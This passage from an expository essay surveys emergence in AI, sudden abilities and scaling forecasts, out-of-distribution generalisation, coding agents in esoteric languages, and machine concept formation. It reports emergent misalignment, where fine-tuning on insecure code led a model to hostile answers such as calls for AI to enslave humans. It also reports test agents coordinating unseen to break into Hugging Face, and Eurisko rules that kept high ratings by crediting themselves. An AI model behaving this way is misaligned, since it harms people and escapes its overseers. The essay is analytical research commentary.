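Some philosophers use "emergence" in a stronger sense. Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, calls a phenomenon strongly emergent if nobody could deduce it, even in principle, from the facts about the parts. Gliders in the Game of Life don't qualify, because they follow from the game's rules. He thinks consciousness is the only clear case, because a colour-blind scientist who knew every physical fact about brains still couldn't deduce what it is like to see red.

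Strong emergence would seriously hamper forecasting if wholes could also change how their parts behave. A simulation built from the laws for the parts would then make wrong predictions even if it contained no mistakes. Chalmers considers this coherent but knows of no compelling evidence for it outside some interpretations of quantum mechanics. Bedau goes further in *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, arguing that strong emergence plays no part in contemporary science.

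The R pentomino also differs from the first swim bladder. A square of 20 × 20 cells has 2^400 possible states, and anyone can write a program that lists them all, whereas Kauffman claims that nobody can list the uses of a screwdriver. Each state of the pattern is an example of novelty within a known space. Nobody could identify the state at step 1,103 without computing the steps. The rules, however, do not contain the term "glider". Somebody had to watch the game and notice that the same five-cell shapes kept moving across the grid.

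### Sudden abilities in language models

Training a neural network resembles running the Game of Life in one respect. The developers know the starting parameters, the data and the rule that adjusts the parameters, so in principle they could calculate the finished model with pencil and paper, but in practice they have to train it to find out what it can do. A trial run of their largest models would cost too much, so they train smaller ones and extrapolate.

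Extrapolating from small models works well for average loss on text, the −log p measure from the discussion of Solomonoff's mixture. Loss falls smoothly as models grow, a trend researchers have followed over more than seven orders of magnitude. Particular abilities seemed to behave differently. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of tasks on which small models did no better than chance and large ones did much better. They called these abilities emergent because nobody could predict them by extrapolating from the small models. On arithmetic problems, for example, versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and then improved sharply.

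One of their cases shows how such a forecast can fail. In the Word in Context test, a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance, even at its largest size. Its developers suggested that the network's design or training objective might be the cause, and proposed a different kind of model. Google's PaLM later passed the test at 540 billion parameters without that redesign.

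Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose an answer has ten digits and a model gets each digit right with probability p. If only a completely correct answer counts, the score is p^10. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the score goes from 0.1% to 2.8% to 35%. On a graph this looks like a sudden new ability, although p rose by the same amount each time. When Schaeffer's group used scores that gave partial credit, most of the jumps disappeared.

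Wei and colleagues had already found that loss on six of the tasks improved in small models whose scores stayed near chance. But they thought scoring did not fully explain the jumps, since some occurred on multiple-choice tasks, where answers can't be partly correct. They also noted that the improvement in loss had not let them predict the model size at which scores would rise. Schaeffer's explanation is most useful for forecasting when a formula as simple as p^10 links the smooth measure to the final score.

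Later work has found some jumps that better scoring doesn't remove. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models by their loss instead of their size. On some tasks, performance improved only once loss fell below a threshold, even on continuous measures. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes on several continuous measures at once during the training of a small model.

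Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that models of the same size can differ sharply in ability because of their random seed, the number that determines a network's starting parameters and the order of its data. Both sides had missed this, and researchers usually train only one model of each size. Zhao's group trained hundreds of small models, with those of the same size differing only in seed. The models practised addition with numbers of up to 35 digits and then had to add numbers of 40 digits. At many sizes the results fell into two clusters, one of models that did well and one of models that failed. The clusters remained when the group replaced right-or-wrong scoring with a continuous measure of error.

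The proportion of models that succeeded mostly rose gradually with size. A researcher who trained only one model of each size might see a sudden jump or a smooth improvement, depending on luck. The one real threshold was three layers, below which no model learned to handle the longer numbers, but most models needed well over three layers to succeed.

The group then took a language model with half a billion parameters, randomised its last layers 80 times, and trained each copy on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. When 10% of the mixture was questions, one cluster of copies scored near zero because they never learned the answer format, while the others scored at or above chance. A model three times as large scored around chance or better every time. Randomising the last layers takes less compute than training a large model from scratch but is only a substitute for it, so the biggest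 models may behave differently.

If language models acquire abilities as unpredictably as random Game of Life grids produce gliders, a forecaster can estimate the probability that a model of a given size will acquire an ability, but not whether the next one will. Such an estimate is of little use to a company that can afford only one training run. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of these abilities as contested.

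Part of the disagreement is over what "emergent" means. Most of this literature uses it to mean "sudden", as *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) points out, but weak emergence in Bedau's sense can be gradual. An ability that improves smoothly may still surprise people if nobody thought to test for it.

### Emergent misalignment

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues describe a surprise of this kind. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o further training on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies insecure code without mentioning the flaw. When they then asked the model a selected set of open-ended questions about other subjects, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans, while the original model never did. On a wider set of questions, the rate was about 6%.

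The group also trained a model on code with the same flaws, but in these examples the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. This model didn't become hostile, so the apparent intention behind the code mattered too. The researchers could not fully explain why training on one narrow fault affected so much else.

Researchers discovered emergent misalignment by accident. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) reports that experts surveyed before publication failed to predict it. Turner's group also produced the effect in a model with only half a billion parameters, so many researchers could have run the experiment years earlier if they had thought of it. The hostile answers were all strings of ordinary words, which the model was already known to be able to produce, but the experts had no reason to connect insecure code with hostility.

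### Overall trends and particular results

Forecasts of AI progress have predicted averages better than particular results. The research institute Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into a single capabilities index. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, it estimated that the best score had grown by about 15 points a year since April 2024. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, so growth at that rate would give about 166 by September 2026. Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 167.

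This trend may not last. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the index grew only about half as fast before April 2024, so extending the earlier trend would have produced forecasts that were much too low. Even someone who forecast the index accurately would have learned little about what the new models could do. Between March and September 2026, the index rose at roughly its usual rate, while the best score on the ARC-AGI-3 games went from almost zero to well over half.

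Experts have done worse on particular tests. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys specialists and people with good forecasting records, got a median forecast of 14% for a hard coding test on which a model scored 33%. One test isn't much evidence, but the institute also said in 2026 that recent results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. If the errors are mostly in the same direction, forecasters can correct for them without understanding any particular ability better.

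Interactions between systems also make outcomes harder to predict. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The evaluation organisation METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI had not anticipated that the agents would work together, and it did not identify them as the likely attackers until 20 July, a week after the attack ended. Testing the agents one at a time could not have shown what so many would do together.

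### A limit of principle or of effort?

Most of these surprises seem to come from limited effort, if that includes not having thought of the right question. Discovering emergent misalignment took a small experiment, not a shortcut through an irreducible computation. Training a larger model settled the question for Word in Context, though at great expense.

*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that developers could better predict emergent abilities by finding the loss thresholds at which different classes of ability appear. They could then watch the loss during training and test for a dangerous ability when the model approached its threshold. The hope is that this would turn "unknown unknowns" into "known unknowns". But developers can find a threshold only for an ability that somebody has already thought of and knows how to measure, so it is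 already a known unknown. The method might help predict when a suspected ability will appear, but it would be less help with outcomes nobody expected, such as emergent misalignment.

No test can certify every possible AI system against every possible fault, even in principle, because no general procedure can determine what every program will eventually do. A developer can find out how one model responds to one question by asking it, but can try only a tiny sample of the possible questions. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10^400 strings of 100 words.

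A sample can still establish a rate, as it does for gliders. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one question in 10,000. If the developer tests it on 30,000 questions like those that users will ask, the developer has a 95% chance of seeing at least one dangerous answer. With only 1,000 questions, the chance is about 10%. If the model then answers a hundred million questions on its first day of use, about 10,000 of the answers will be dangerous.

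## Do trained systems work beyond the data they learned from?

A developer who tests a model on 30,000 questions learns how it will do on similar questions, but may not learn how it will do if users start asking about something else. Researchers disagree about how well trained systems cope with such changes, and their results seem to conflict. In one 2026 study, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved no more than 11% of a set of programming problems in each of five obscure languages. In another, it solved nearly all of the same problems in four of those languages.

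### Two rules that fit the same data

Suppose the delivery robot has carried parcels of up to 10 kilograms and has never needed extra distance to brake. Let x be a parcel's weight in tens of kilograms. One rule that fits this experience is f(x) = 0, so no parcel adds to the braking distance. Another is g(x) = max(0, x − 1), so every 10 kilograms after the first 10 add one metre. Both rules give 0 for every x between 0 and 1, but for a 30-kilogram parcel (x = 3), f gives 0 and g gives 2 metres.

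Carrying a million more light parcels would not show the robot which rule is right. To choose between f and g, it must either try a heavy parcel or make an assumption. A preference for simple rules favours f, while some knowledge of physics favours g or a similar rule. This is the no-free-lunch problem with the added difficulty that the untried cases lie outside the range of the old ones.

### How much error a change can add

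If the new cases are not too different from the old ones, there is a limit to how much worse a system can do. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) proved this in *A theory of learning from different domains* for systems that sort cases into two classes:

error on new data ≤ error on old data + distance + best joint error

Suppose the robot learned in an office to judge from photographs which doors are locked, and then moves to a hospital. It is wrong about 5% of the office doors. The best joint error is the lowest total error across the two buildings that any rule available to the robot can achieve. If the best rule is wrong about 1% of doors in the office and 2% in the hospital, the best joint error is 3%. Two rules the robot could use may disagree more often in one building than in the other. The distance is the largest such difference for any pair of rules, say 20 percentage points.

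In the office, the robot's rule is wrong on 5% of doors and the best joint rule on 1%, so the two disagree on at most 6%. In the hospital, they can disagree on at most 20 percentage points more, or 26%. Since the best joint rule is wrong on 2% of hospital doors, the robot's rule is wrong on at most 28% of them, which is 5% + 20% + (1% + 2%).

The bound describes the worst case, and the robot may do much better. The bound is uninformative when the new cases are very different from the old ones. When the robot has to decide whether a parcel needs extra braking distance, the two braking rules give the same answer for every light parcel and opposite answers for every heavy one. If the robot switches from light parcels to heavy ones, the distance is 100 points, and the bound doesn't rule out the robot being wrong every time. Calculating the best joint error also requires knowing the right answers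 in the new building.

In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (2010), Ben-David, Lu and colleagues considered a learner that has the right answers for old cases but only unlabelled examples of new ones. They proved that every learning method can fail unless the old and new inputs are similar and at least one of the rules available to the learner works well on both. This is true even when the rule linking inputs to answers stays the same, as it does in a covariate shift.

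The heavy parcels show what can go wrong when the inputs are not similar. The physics of braking is unchanged and one rule works for all parcels, but the data aren't enough to identify it. The other condition can fail even if the buildings look alike. Suppose the office has only even-numbered doors, and those up to 50 open with a push and the rest with a pull. The hospital has only odd-numbered doors, and those up to 50 open with a pull and the rest with a push. If the robot considers only rules that split the numbers at one point, the two sets of doors look almost the same to it. No door number requires a push in one building and a pull in the other, because no number occurs in both. But a robot that was always right in the office will be wrong at nearly every hospital door.

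These results apply only to learners that get no feedback from the new setting. A robot that can push a hospital door and see whether it opens can avoid these limits by learning from what happens.

### Causes and correlations

Some changes break a pattern that held throughout the training data. Suppose a green lamp in the office usually goes with an open door. The door may control the lamp, or the lamp's circuit may also drive the door's motor. Records of ordinary days could fit either explanation. If an electrician then fixes the lamp permanently on green, the door carries on as before in the first case but stays open in the second.

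Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that an agent that makes good decisions under a large enough set of such changes must have learned an approximate model of the causes at work. The closer its decisions are to the best possible, the more accurate the model must be.

The proof works by inferring the model from the agent's choices. Suppose the robot has to pick a route before it can see the door. The direct route earns 1 point if the door is open and nothing if it is shut, while a detour always earns 0.7. A robot that chooses well takes the direct route only if the probability that the door is open is above 0.7. Now suppose the lamp is fixed on green and a caretaker wedges the door open on a share of days, chosen at random. The robot knows the lamp's setting and the share, but not which days were chosen. If it switches to the direct route when the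 share reaches 0.4, it must expect the door to be open on half of the other days, because 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. An observer can repeat this with the lamp fixed on red. If the robot switches at the same share, its choices imply that the lamp does not affect the door. Enough experiments of this kind reveal the rest of the causal model.

The theorem assumes that the agent knows what has changed, and that its decision does not affect the conditions that determine its reward. Choosing a route, for example, does not open the door. An agent that copes with only two or three changes might be relying on a correlation that happened to hold in those cases. The theorem also takes the list of variables as given, so a robot with a perfect causal model of lamps, motors and ordinary doors still has no variable for the timing of a paternoster.

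Critics often say that trained systems learn only correlations. The theorem suggests a way to test this claim, though it does not settle it. A system that keeps making good decisions while experimenters change many different things has learned something about causes, however it was trained.

### Tests that were easier than they looked

In 2021, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues published WILDS, a collection of tests based on changes that happen in practice, such as a new hospital or camera. In one test, a system looked for tumours in tissue images. It was right about 93% of the time on images from the hospitals that supplied its training data, but only about 70% on images from another hospital. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a test suite called DomainBed to compare methods meant to prevent such drops in accuracy. When they tuned every method with equal care, none did much better than ordinary training.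 Both projects date from before most developers began with models trained on very broad data, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest.

*Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (2025), by Li and colleagues, found that many tests of this kind do not take a system very far from its training data. The team set up more than 700 tests in which models had to predict the properties of materials with a chemistry or crystal symmetry missing from the training data. For example, a model might be trained only on compounds without a certain element, then tested on compounds that contain it. The models, including fairly simple ones, did well on most of these tests.

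The group then looked at where the test materials lay in the space of numerical descriptions that the models used. In most tests, the materials were in regions that the training data covered well. For instance, a compound of a metal absent from the training data may closely resemble compounds of similar metals. The models did badly mainly when the test materials lay outside the covered regions, where more data or longer training helped little and sometimes made the results worse.

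A chemist would regard an element missing from the training data as new to the model, but the data may still contain plenty of relevant examples. A test that counts such cases as out-of-distribution will make the model look better at handling novelty than it is.

### Programs with known distances

To avoid this problem, an experimenter has to know how far each test case is from the training data. Voigt and colleagues could measure this distance because they had listed all the roughly 7 million arithmetic programs their transformers might have to write. They trained on a million programs and used 1,000 others for each test. They measured distance in two ways, by how a program is built and by the shape of the curve it produces.

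The result depended on how the test programs differed from the training data. When the programs had an unfamiliar structure, the models' success rate on the first attempt fell from 18.8% to 13.0%. When the programs produced unfamiliar curves, the rate was 13.1%, the same as for familiar curves. The models could therefore produce new behaviour as often as familiar behaviour, provided that a program with a familiar structure could generate it.

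The choice of training data also mattered. Models trained on a wide variety of curves did very well on similar tests, scoring 30.5%, but scored only about 10% when the test programs came from a different mixture. Models trained on a mixture of varied structures and curves scored about 19% on every test, so they performed below the best possible level on familiar cases but better when the test programs changed.

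Voigt and colleagues conclude that transformers struggle severely with unfamiliar structures. But the models still solved more than two-thirds as many of these problems as familiar ones, so some of their ability carried over beyond the training data. In the tests with a changed distribution, the problems they solved were on average closer to a training example than the ones they failed.

The researchers suspect that large language models do well on coding tests for a similar reason: they have so much training data that almost every problem is close to something in it. That may be true, but these experiments are weak evidence for it. The networks had at most eight layers, trained for no more than a day on a single graphics card, and had to write the program without reasoning about it first. Larger networks did better, but each equal gain took several times as much computing power as the last.

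### Obscure programming languages

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested large language models on programming languages they had probably seen little of. The models had to solve 80 ordinary problems, ranging from adding two numbers to classic algorithms, in five "esoteric" languages, which are awkward by design. Brainfuck has eight commands, which do little more than move along a row of memory cells and add or subtract one. To print the letter A, a program has to build up the letter's code, 65, in this way. In Whitespace, only spaces, tabs and line breaks count. Programs in Shakespeare read like plays.

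A programmer could solve all 80 problems in any of these languages, since each can express any computation. The best models solved all of them in Python and JavaScript. But none of the five models solved more than 11.2% of the problems in any esoteric language, even when given the language's documentation, and all their successes were among the easiest 20 problems. Adding three worked examples raised scores by an average of 0.8 points. Showing the model the result of running its program and letting it try again, up to five times, helped more, and GPT-5.4 reached 11.2% this way.

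A few months later, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) tested coding agents on the same problems. The agents could write files, run programs as often as they liked, and keep their files from one problem to the next. They could submit up to three answers per problem, and after each submission they were shown only how many of six hidden tests it had passed. The study left out Unlambda, the fifth language, because it ran too slowly.

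Two models were tested in both studies. The next table gives the percentage of problems each solved, using its best result from the first study. The second column gives the number of projects tagged with each language on the code-sharing site GitHub.

| Language | GitHub projects | GPT-5.4, first study | GPT-5.4 as an agent | Kimi K2.5, first study | Kimi K2.5 as an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
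| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2 | 98.8 | 0 | 5.0 |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 31.3 |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2 | 100 | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5 | 100 | 1.2 | 2.5 |

GPT-5.4 evidently could solve these problems, but not under the conditions of the first study. It probably had not memorised the answers, because it came out shortly before the benchmark did.

In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the strongest agents often wrote Python programs to generate the code instead of writing it directly. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 submitted a 1,884-character Brainfuck program that it had written directly, and the program failed. The agent then wrote a Python program that generated 24,500 characters of Brainfuck, which passed all the tests. In Python, an agent can name a memory cell and reuse working arithmetic, whereas in Brainfuck it has to keep track of every position itself.

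When the researchers banned this method, GPT-5.4's score in Brainfuck fell from 79 problems to 29, and Opus 4.6's fell from 64 to 27. JavaScript worked about as well as Python, so the agents mainly needed a familiar language to build their programs in. Even with the ban, GPT-5.4 solved 36% of the problems, compared with 6.2% in the first study. Having unlimited trials probably explains much of that difference.

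Weaker agents did not benefit much from being told about the method. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still solved 12 of the Brainfuck problems when given written advice based on the strong agents' work. It solved 64 when given a small library of working Python tools that contained no solved problems. The same library raised the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 only from 4 to 7. More test runs helped Opus but did little for Haiku, which suggests that feedback is useful only to a system that can work out what to do with it.

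These differences were hard to predict from scores on familiar work. The six agents scored between 73.0% and 79.6% on SWE-bench Verified, a test based on real repairs to Python software, but their averages in the four esoteric languages ranged from 11.3% to 99.7%. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest average despite scoring 76.8% on the Python test.

### How can anyone tell what is unfamiliar?

These languages are rare, but that doesn't prove they lie outside the models' training distribution. The companies behind the strongest models do not publish their training data, so Sharma and Chopra used GitHub project counts as a rough substitute. The EsoLang-Bench project page describes training data for these languages as 5,000 to 100,000 times scarcer than for Python, but the revised paper counts between 340 and just over 60,000 times fewer projects. Sharma and colleagues claim only that the languages are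 much less common than mainstream ones, not that they are out-of-distribution in the formal sense.

Rarity was also a poor guide to difficulty. Brainfuck is by far the most common of the four languages the agents used, but Sonnet 4.6 solved only 15% of the problems in it, compared with 100% in Whitespace. Some of the low scores must come from how awkward a language is to write, which would hinder even a programmer who had seen thousands of examples.

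In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) faced a similar difficulty when studying typos. To be confident that typos were new to the model, they first trained a small network from scratch on simple stories that contained none. They then studied larger models whose training data they did not control. Putting a typo in 5% of the words of a broad exam-style test lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model from Meta, from 66.7% to 51.0%. The accuracy of GPT-5-thinking-nano, a small reasoning model, fell from 91.3% to 86.5%, although its written reasoning suggested that it usually detected the typos.

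The researchers treat these typos as out-of-distribution too, but the web is full of typing errors, and Llama must have been trained on many of them. Perhaps they are unusual in exam questions. Typos can also remove information. One wrong letter in the name of a chemical may change the question, and a person would lose marks as well. The results show that small changes can badly harm performance, but not whether unfamiliarity is the cause.

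The group suggests looking at what happens inside the network. They used a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to break down a small network's activity into separate features. When every word of a story contained a typo, the small network activated nearly 30% more features than for clean text. This measurement doesn't need the training data, but it shows how unusual an input is for the network, which may differ from how rare it was in the data.

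Even with full access to the training data, there might be no single answer to whether an input is new to a model. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, point out that developers train a large model in several stages, each with its own data. An input can be familiar from one stage and new to another. Suppose the robot's model read about paternosters on the web, but its later training in how to drive included only doors and ordinary lifts. It could then explain what a paternoster is and still be unable to board one. A few practice runs might fix that, but more web pages would not.

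### A horizon for language models?

Some researchers think there is a boundary that no model of the present kind can cross. Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026), in *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*, hold that a language model cannot reliably do a task that requires something outside the convex hull of its training data, depends on causes not reflected in the correlations it has learned, or concerns something that happened after the training data ended. The convex hull is the region enclosed by a rubber sheet stretched around all the training examples.

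Their test was a short circuit whose voltage was limited by diodes, which let current through easily in only one direction. They asked a model of the GPT-5.2 class to write a program that would generate data from such an experiment, once with only basic figures and once with a full description of the procedure. They then compared the results with real measurements.

In a real experiment, separate sensors measure voltage and current, and each adds its own noise, so the readings never fit Ohm's law exactly. The real data deviated from it by about 0.006 ohms. The data from the model's first program deviated by about 5 × 10^−17 ohms, which is only rounding error, because the program had calculated one quantity from the other instead of simulating two independent measurements. When given the full description, the model made different mistakes. All its voltages stayed below 0.3 volts, where the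 diodes have hardly any effect, so the data left out the behaviour the experiment was about.

These failures are good evidence that nobody should use invented measurements in place of real ones. They are weaker evidence that trained systems can't work beyond the data they learned from. Sensor noise is a standard subject in engineering textbooks, so the model was probably trained on a good deal of text about it and failed to apply it. The study also tested only one type of experiment. And people can't produce trustworthy measurements of a circuit without measuring it either.

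The convex hull condition has a more basic problem, which the ten office doors illustrate. If we write 1 for an open door and 0 for a shut one, each arrangement is a list of ten numbers, and the 1,024 arrangements are the corners of a ten-dimensional cube. No corner of a cube lies in the convex hull of the others. If a robot had met 1,023 of the arrangements, the last one would therefore lie beyond its horizon, but the robot's route planner can handle that one as easily as any other. Kimuya and colleagues allow cases to be described by other sets of numbers, but then the position of the horizon depends on the description chosen.

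They also make the claim difficult to disprove. If a future model seems to cross the horizon, they want evidence that its design has changed in one of the ways they recommend, and would not accept better test scores on tasks still inside the hull. Without an independent way to find the hull, a critic could say after any success that the task must have been inside it. The claim that everything a program finds was already implicit in its design has much the same problem.

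The third condition is the strongest part of the argument. A model whose training ended in June cannot know who won an election in July, but it can predict much else about July because most things carry on as before. The paper seems to accept this, since it predicts that the model will fail when the future departs from past patterns.

### Can tools and feedback get round the limits?

Wang and colleagues agree that fixed models have limits, because adjusting a model's parameters cannot supply a fact that is missing from all the training data. They also think some tasks, such as multiplying very long numbers exactly, are better left to other software. They propose surrounding the model with a system that can search for documents, use a calculator, split a problem into parts or ask a person. The system would also check its answer and try again if something is wrong.

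They define the problems such a system can handle as those the model could already handle, plus those that some sequence of calls to its tools would solve. The system can therefore handle at least as much as the model alone, a result they admit is tautological. The definition also leaves out the hardest part, since the agent may never find a sequence that works even if one exists. Kimi K2.5 had the same kinds of tools as GPT-5.4 for the esoteric languages but solved only 11.3% of the problems.

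They concede that tools bring new ways to fail, since a search can return the wrong document and mistakes can build up over many steps. They reply that people can inspect a document or check a calculation more easily than they can examine a mistake inside a network. This helps when somebody has time to look, but it offers less protection to a robot that acts on the wrong document immediately.

Their paper reports no new experiments, but the coding results give some support to their main claim. The same model failed at almost every problem until it had files, an interpreter and unlimited trials, and then it solved almost all of them. The agents did not meet the group's strict definition, which also requires a system to be able to update its own parameters, but they solved the problems without that ability.

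The two sides are closer than they seem. Kimuya and colleagues say that a model could overcome the problem of the convex hull by calling a physics simulator, though they would no longer call the result a pure language model. The remaining disagreement is partly about what counts as the system. Someone who wants to know what a network has learned has a reason to test it on its own, while the robot's buyer has a reason to include the maps, sensors and software that came with it.

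Tools also can't help an agent that gets no feedback from the world. An agent can run its program in an interpreter and see within seconds whether it works. With access to the real circuit, an agent could take measurements and correct its program. In the experiment, the model had nothing to measure, so the impossibility results for learners that receive no new answers still apply to it.

### What kind of novelty do the tests measure?

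The tests changed very different things, but each of them left a good deal in place, as the next table shows.

| Test | What was new | What stayed the same | Feedback on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue from another hospital | The look of the images | The two possible answers | None |
| Materials with a missing element | The chemistry | The numbers that describe a material | None |
| Arithmetic programs | Their structure or their curves | The operators and the grammar | None |
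| Exam questions with typos | The spelling | The subjects and the answers | None |
| Esoteric languages, first study | The language | The 80 problems | At most five attempts |
| Esoteric languages, agents | The language | The problems, and access to Python | Unlimited trial runs |
| Diode circuit | The combination of parts and sensors | Voltage, current and time | None |

All of these examples are new, but within a known space. The listed arithmetic programs fall within one by construction. An esoteric language has a fixed set of symbols and complete rules. The materials and the circuit combine familiar quantities in ways that were missing or rare in the data. ARC-AGI-3 probably belongs here too, since each game uses the same grid and keys, although the player has to discover the rules.

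Some of these cases lie outside the training support, and systems often do worse on them. That is a serious problem for anyone who relies on such a system, but it differs from the problem of the revolving door, which the robot's map cannot describe. These tests don't measure whether a system can extend its own description of the world.

The coding agents came closest to working beyond the data they learned from. The strongest ones worked out for themselves which parts a Brainfuck program needs, such as a routine that reserves memory cells or prints a number, and reused those parts in later problems. But these were ordinary programming ideas, which the agents had to rebuild in an unfamiliar language.

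A system can search for knowledge that its model lacks altogether. If an engineer installs a new type of door after a robot's training, the robot might find the manual online and learn what the door is and how to get through it. The robot can cope with the new door this way only because a person has already worked out how to describe it.

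## Can a learning system form concepts it was not given?

If a delivery robot encounters a new type of door that no manual describes, it has to work out a description itself. This would require forming a new concept, and researchers disagree about whether current learning systems can do that.

### Combining, exploring and transforming

The philosopher Margaret Boden distinguished three kinds of creativity. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when somebody first thought of selling petrol at a kiosk. Exploratory creativity finds something new that the rules of an existing style or theory already allowed, such as a new chess opening. Transformational creativity changes the rules, which makes new ideas possible. Boden's examples include Arnold Schoenberg, who gave up the convention that a piece of music has a home key, and the chemist August Kekulé, who proposed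 that the carbon atoms in benzene form a ring, although chemists were used to thinking of such molecules as chains.

Combining and exploring usually produce novelty within a known space, while transforming produces novelty beyond it. Fernandez (2025) explains in *Emerging Ideas* that Boden also distinguished ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new to a whole community. A robot that worked out for itself how to use a revolving door would be creative only in the personal sense, but that would be enough for it to use the door.

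Fernandez also suggests that people hesitate to call a machine creative because creativity seems to require some independence from rules, and an algorithm consists of rules. Fernandez answers that a result can follow from rules and still be creative if we cannot tell from the rules when it will appear. Once somebody spells out the procedure, the result looks less creative, although it has not changed. If so, our impression of a system's creativity depends partly on how well we understand the system. Whether a new concept proves useful is better evidence than that impression.

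To be useful, a new concept has to connect with what the system already holds. The robot could simply add "revolving" as a category alongside "open" and "shut". Or it could change how it describes every door, recording when there is a gap, which would affect its routes, speed and battery use. It could also keep a separate program for revolving doors that hardly affects the rest of its planning. But if it only stores information about them in a file that its planner never uses, it has not acquired a concept.

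### Making a concept and judging its worth

Cao and Yang (2026) argue in *Beyond Fixed Representations* that two gaps separate current AI from open-ended invention. Both involve "primitives", the basic terms in which a system writes its solutions. The vocabulary gap is the difficulty of inventing new primitives and keeping them for later use. The verifier gap is the difficulty of judging whether a new primitive is worth keeping before anyone knows its uses.

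They propose a test with two conditions. Under the first, a concept must save more than it costs. Suppose the robot has 20 tasks, and the shortest program it can find for each is 100 bits long, which makes 2,000 bits in total. A new concept takes 150 bits to define and cuts each program to 80 bits. The total is now 150 + 20 × 80 = 1,750 bits, so the concept passes. In general, the condition is

L(π) + Σ L′(f) < Σ L(f)

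where L(π) is the length of the concept's definition, and L(f) and L′(f) are the lengths of the shortest programs for task f that the system can find without and with the concept. The sums run over all the tasks.

The result depends on how many tasks there are:

| Tasks | Total bits without the concept | Total bits with the concept |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 500 | 550 |
| 8 | 800 | 790 |
| 20 | 2,000 | 1,750 |

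The concept saves 20 bits per task, so the total saving offsets the bits needed to define it only from the eighth task onwards. A robot that judged the concept after five tasks would discard it.

The second condition is that the concept must let the system solve some tasks that it could not otherwise solve within its search budget. Suppose the robot builds programs from ten instructions and has time to try two billion of them. A task that takes 12 steps has 10^12 possible programs, far more than the robot can try. If a new instruction replaces five of those steps, the task takes only eight steps, chosen from 11 instructions. That leaves about 214 million programs, and the robot can try them all. But adding a useless instruction enlarges the search without shortening any program. A task that takes nine steps has a billion possible programs with ten instructions and about 2.4 billion with 11,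 so the robot might run out of time on a task it could previously solve.

Cao and Yang's two conditions do not quite fit together as written, because a task that the system cannot solve is given infinite length. If one task was previously unsolvable, the total without the concept is infinite, so any concept that makes every task solvable passes the first condition, however long its definition. A concept that leaves one task unsolved fails, even if it makes all the others easier. It would make more sense to apply the first condition only to tasks that the system could already solve.

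The verifier gap comes in two forms. In the first, the standard of success is clear but slow or expensive to apply, as with a new drug that needs years of trials. In the second, which Cao and Yang think is harder, no current standard can measure a concept's value because the tasks that would justify it cannot yet be stated. Concepts such as "entropy" and "gene" proved useful in theories and experiments that people could not have described without them. The future uses of a screwdriver are similarly difficult to state in advance.

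Douglas Lenat encountered the verifier gap before he built Cyc. His program Eurisko could revise its own rules of thumb, including those that rated which ideas were worth pursuing. According to Cao and Yang, some rules then kept high ratings by assigning credit to themselves. Lenat also came to think that much of his earlier mathematics program's apparent inventiveness came from its programming language, in which random changes to a short program often produced meaningful mathematics. A concept that seems to be the machine's own may therefore depend heavily on the designer's choice of language.

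Cao and Yang suggest that a system should keep a store of candidate concepts, rate them provisionally by measures such as how much they shorten descriptions, and correct the ratings when real results arrive. They also want training data that shows people inventing concepts, since most text only shows people using them. Human science partly overcomes the verifier gap because many researchers pursue ideas that look useless, and a few of those ideas later matter.

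### A program that builds its own library

DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues published in 2021, already forms concepts in a limited way. It learns to write short programs by alternating between a "wake" phase and a "sleep" phase. In the wake phase, it searches for programs that solve a set of tasks. In the sleep phase, it looks for fragments that recur in its solutions, and turns a fragment into a new library function if this reduces the total length of the library and the solutions. It also trains a neural network to predict which functions a new task will need.

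In one set of tasks, DreamCoder started with basic operations on lists of numbers. It built a function that finds the largest number in a list, and used it to build another that finds the nth largest. With that function, it could sort a list by taking the largest number, the second largest and so on. A sorting program written only in the basic operations would have been far too long to find by direct search. On these tasks, DreamCoder therefore meets both of Cao and Yang's conditions.

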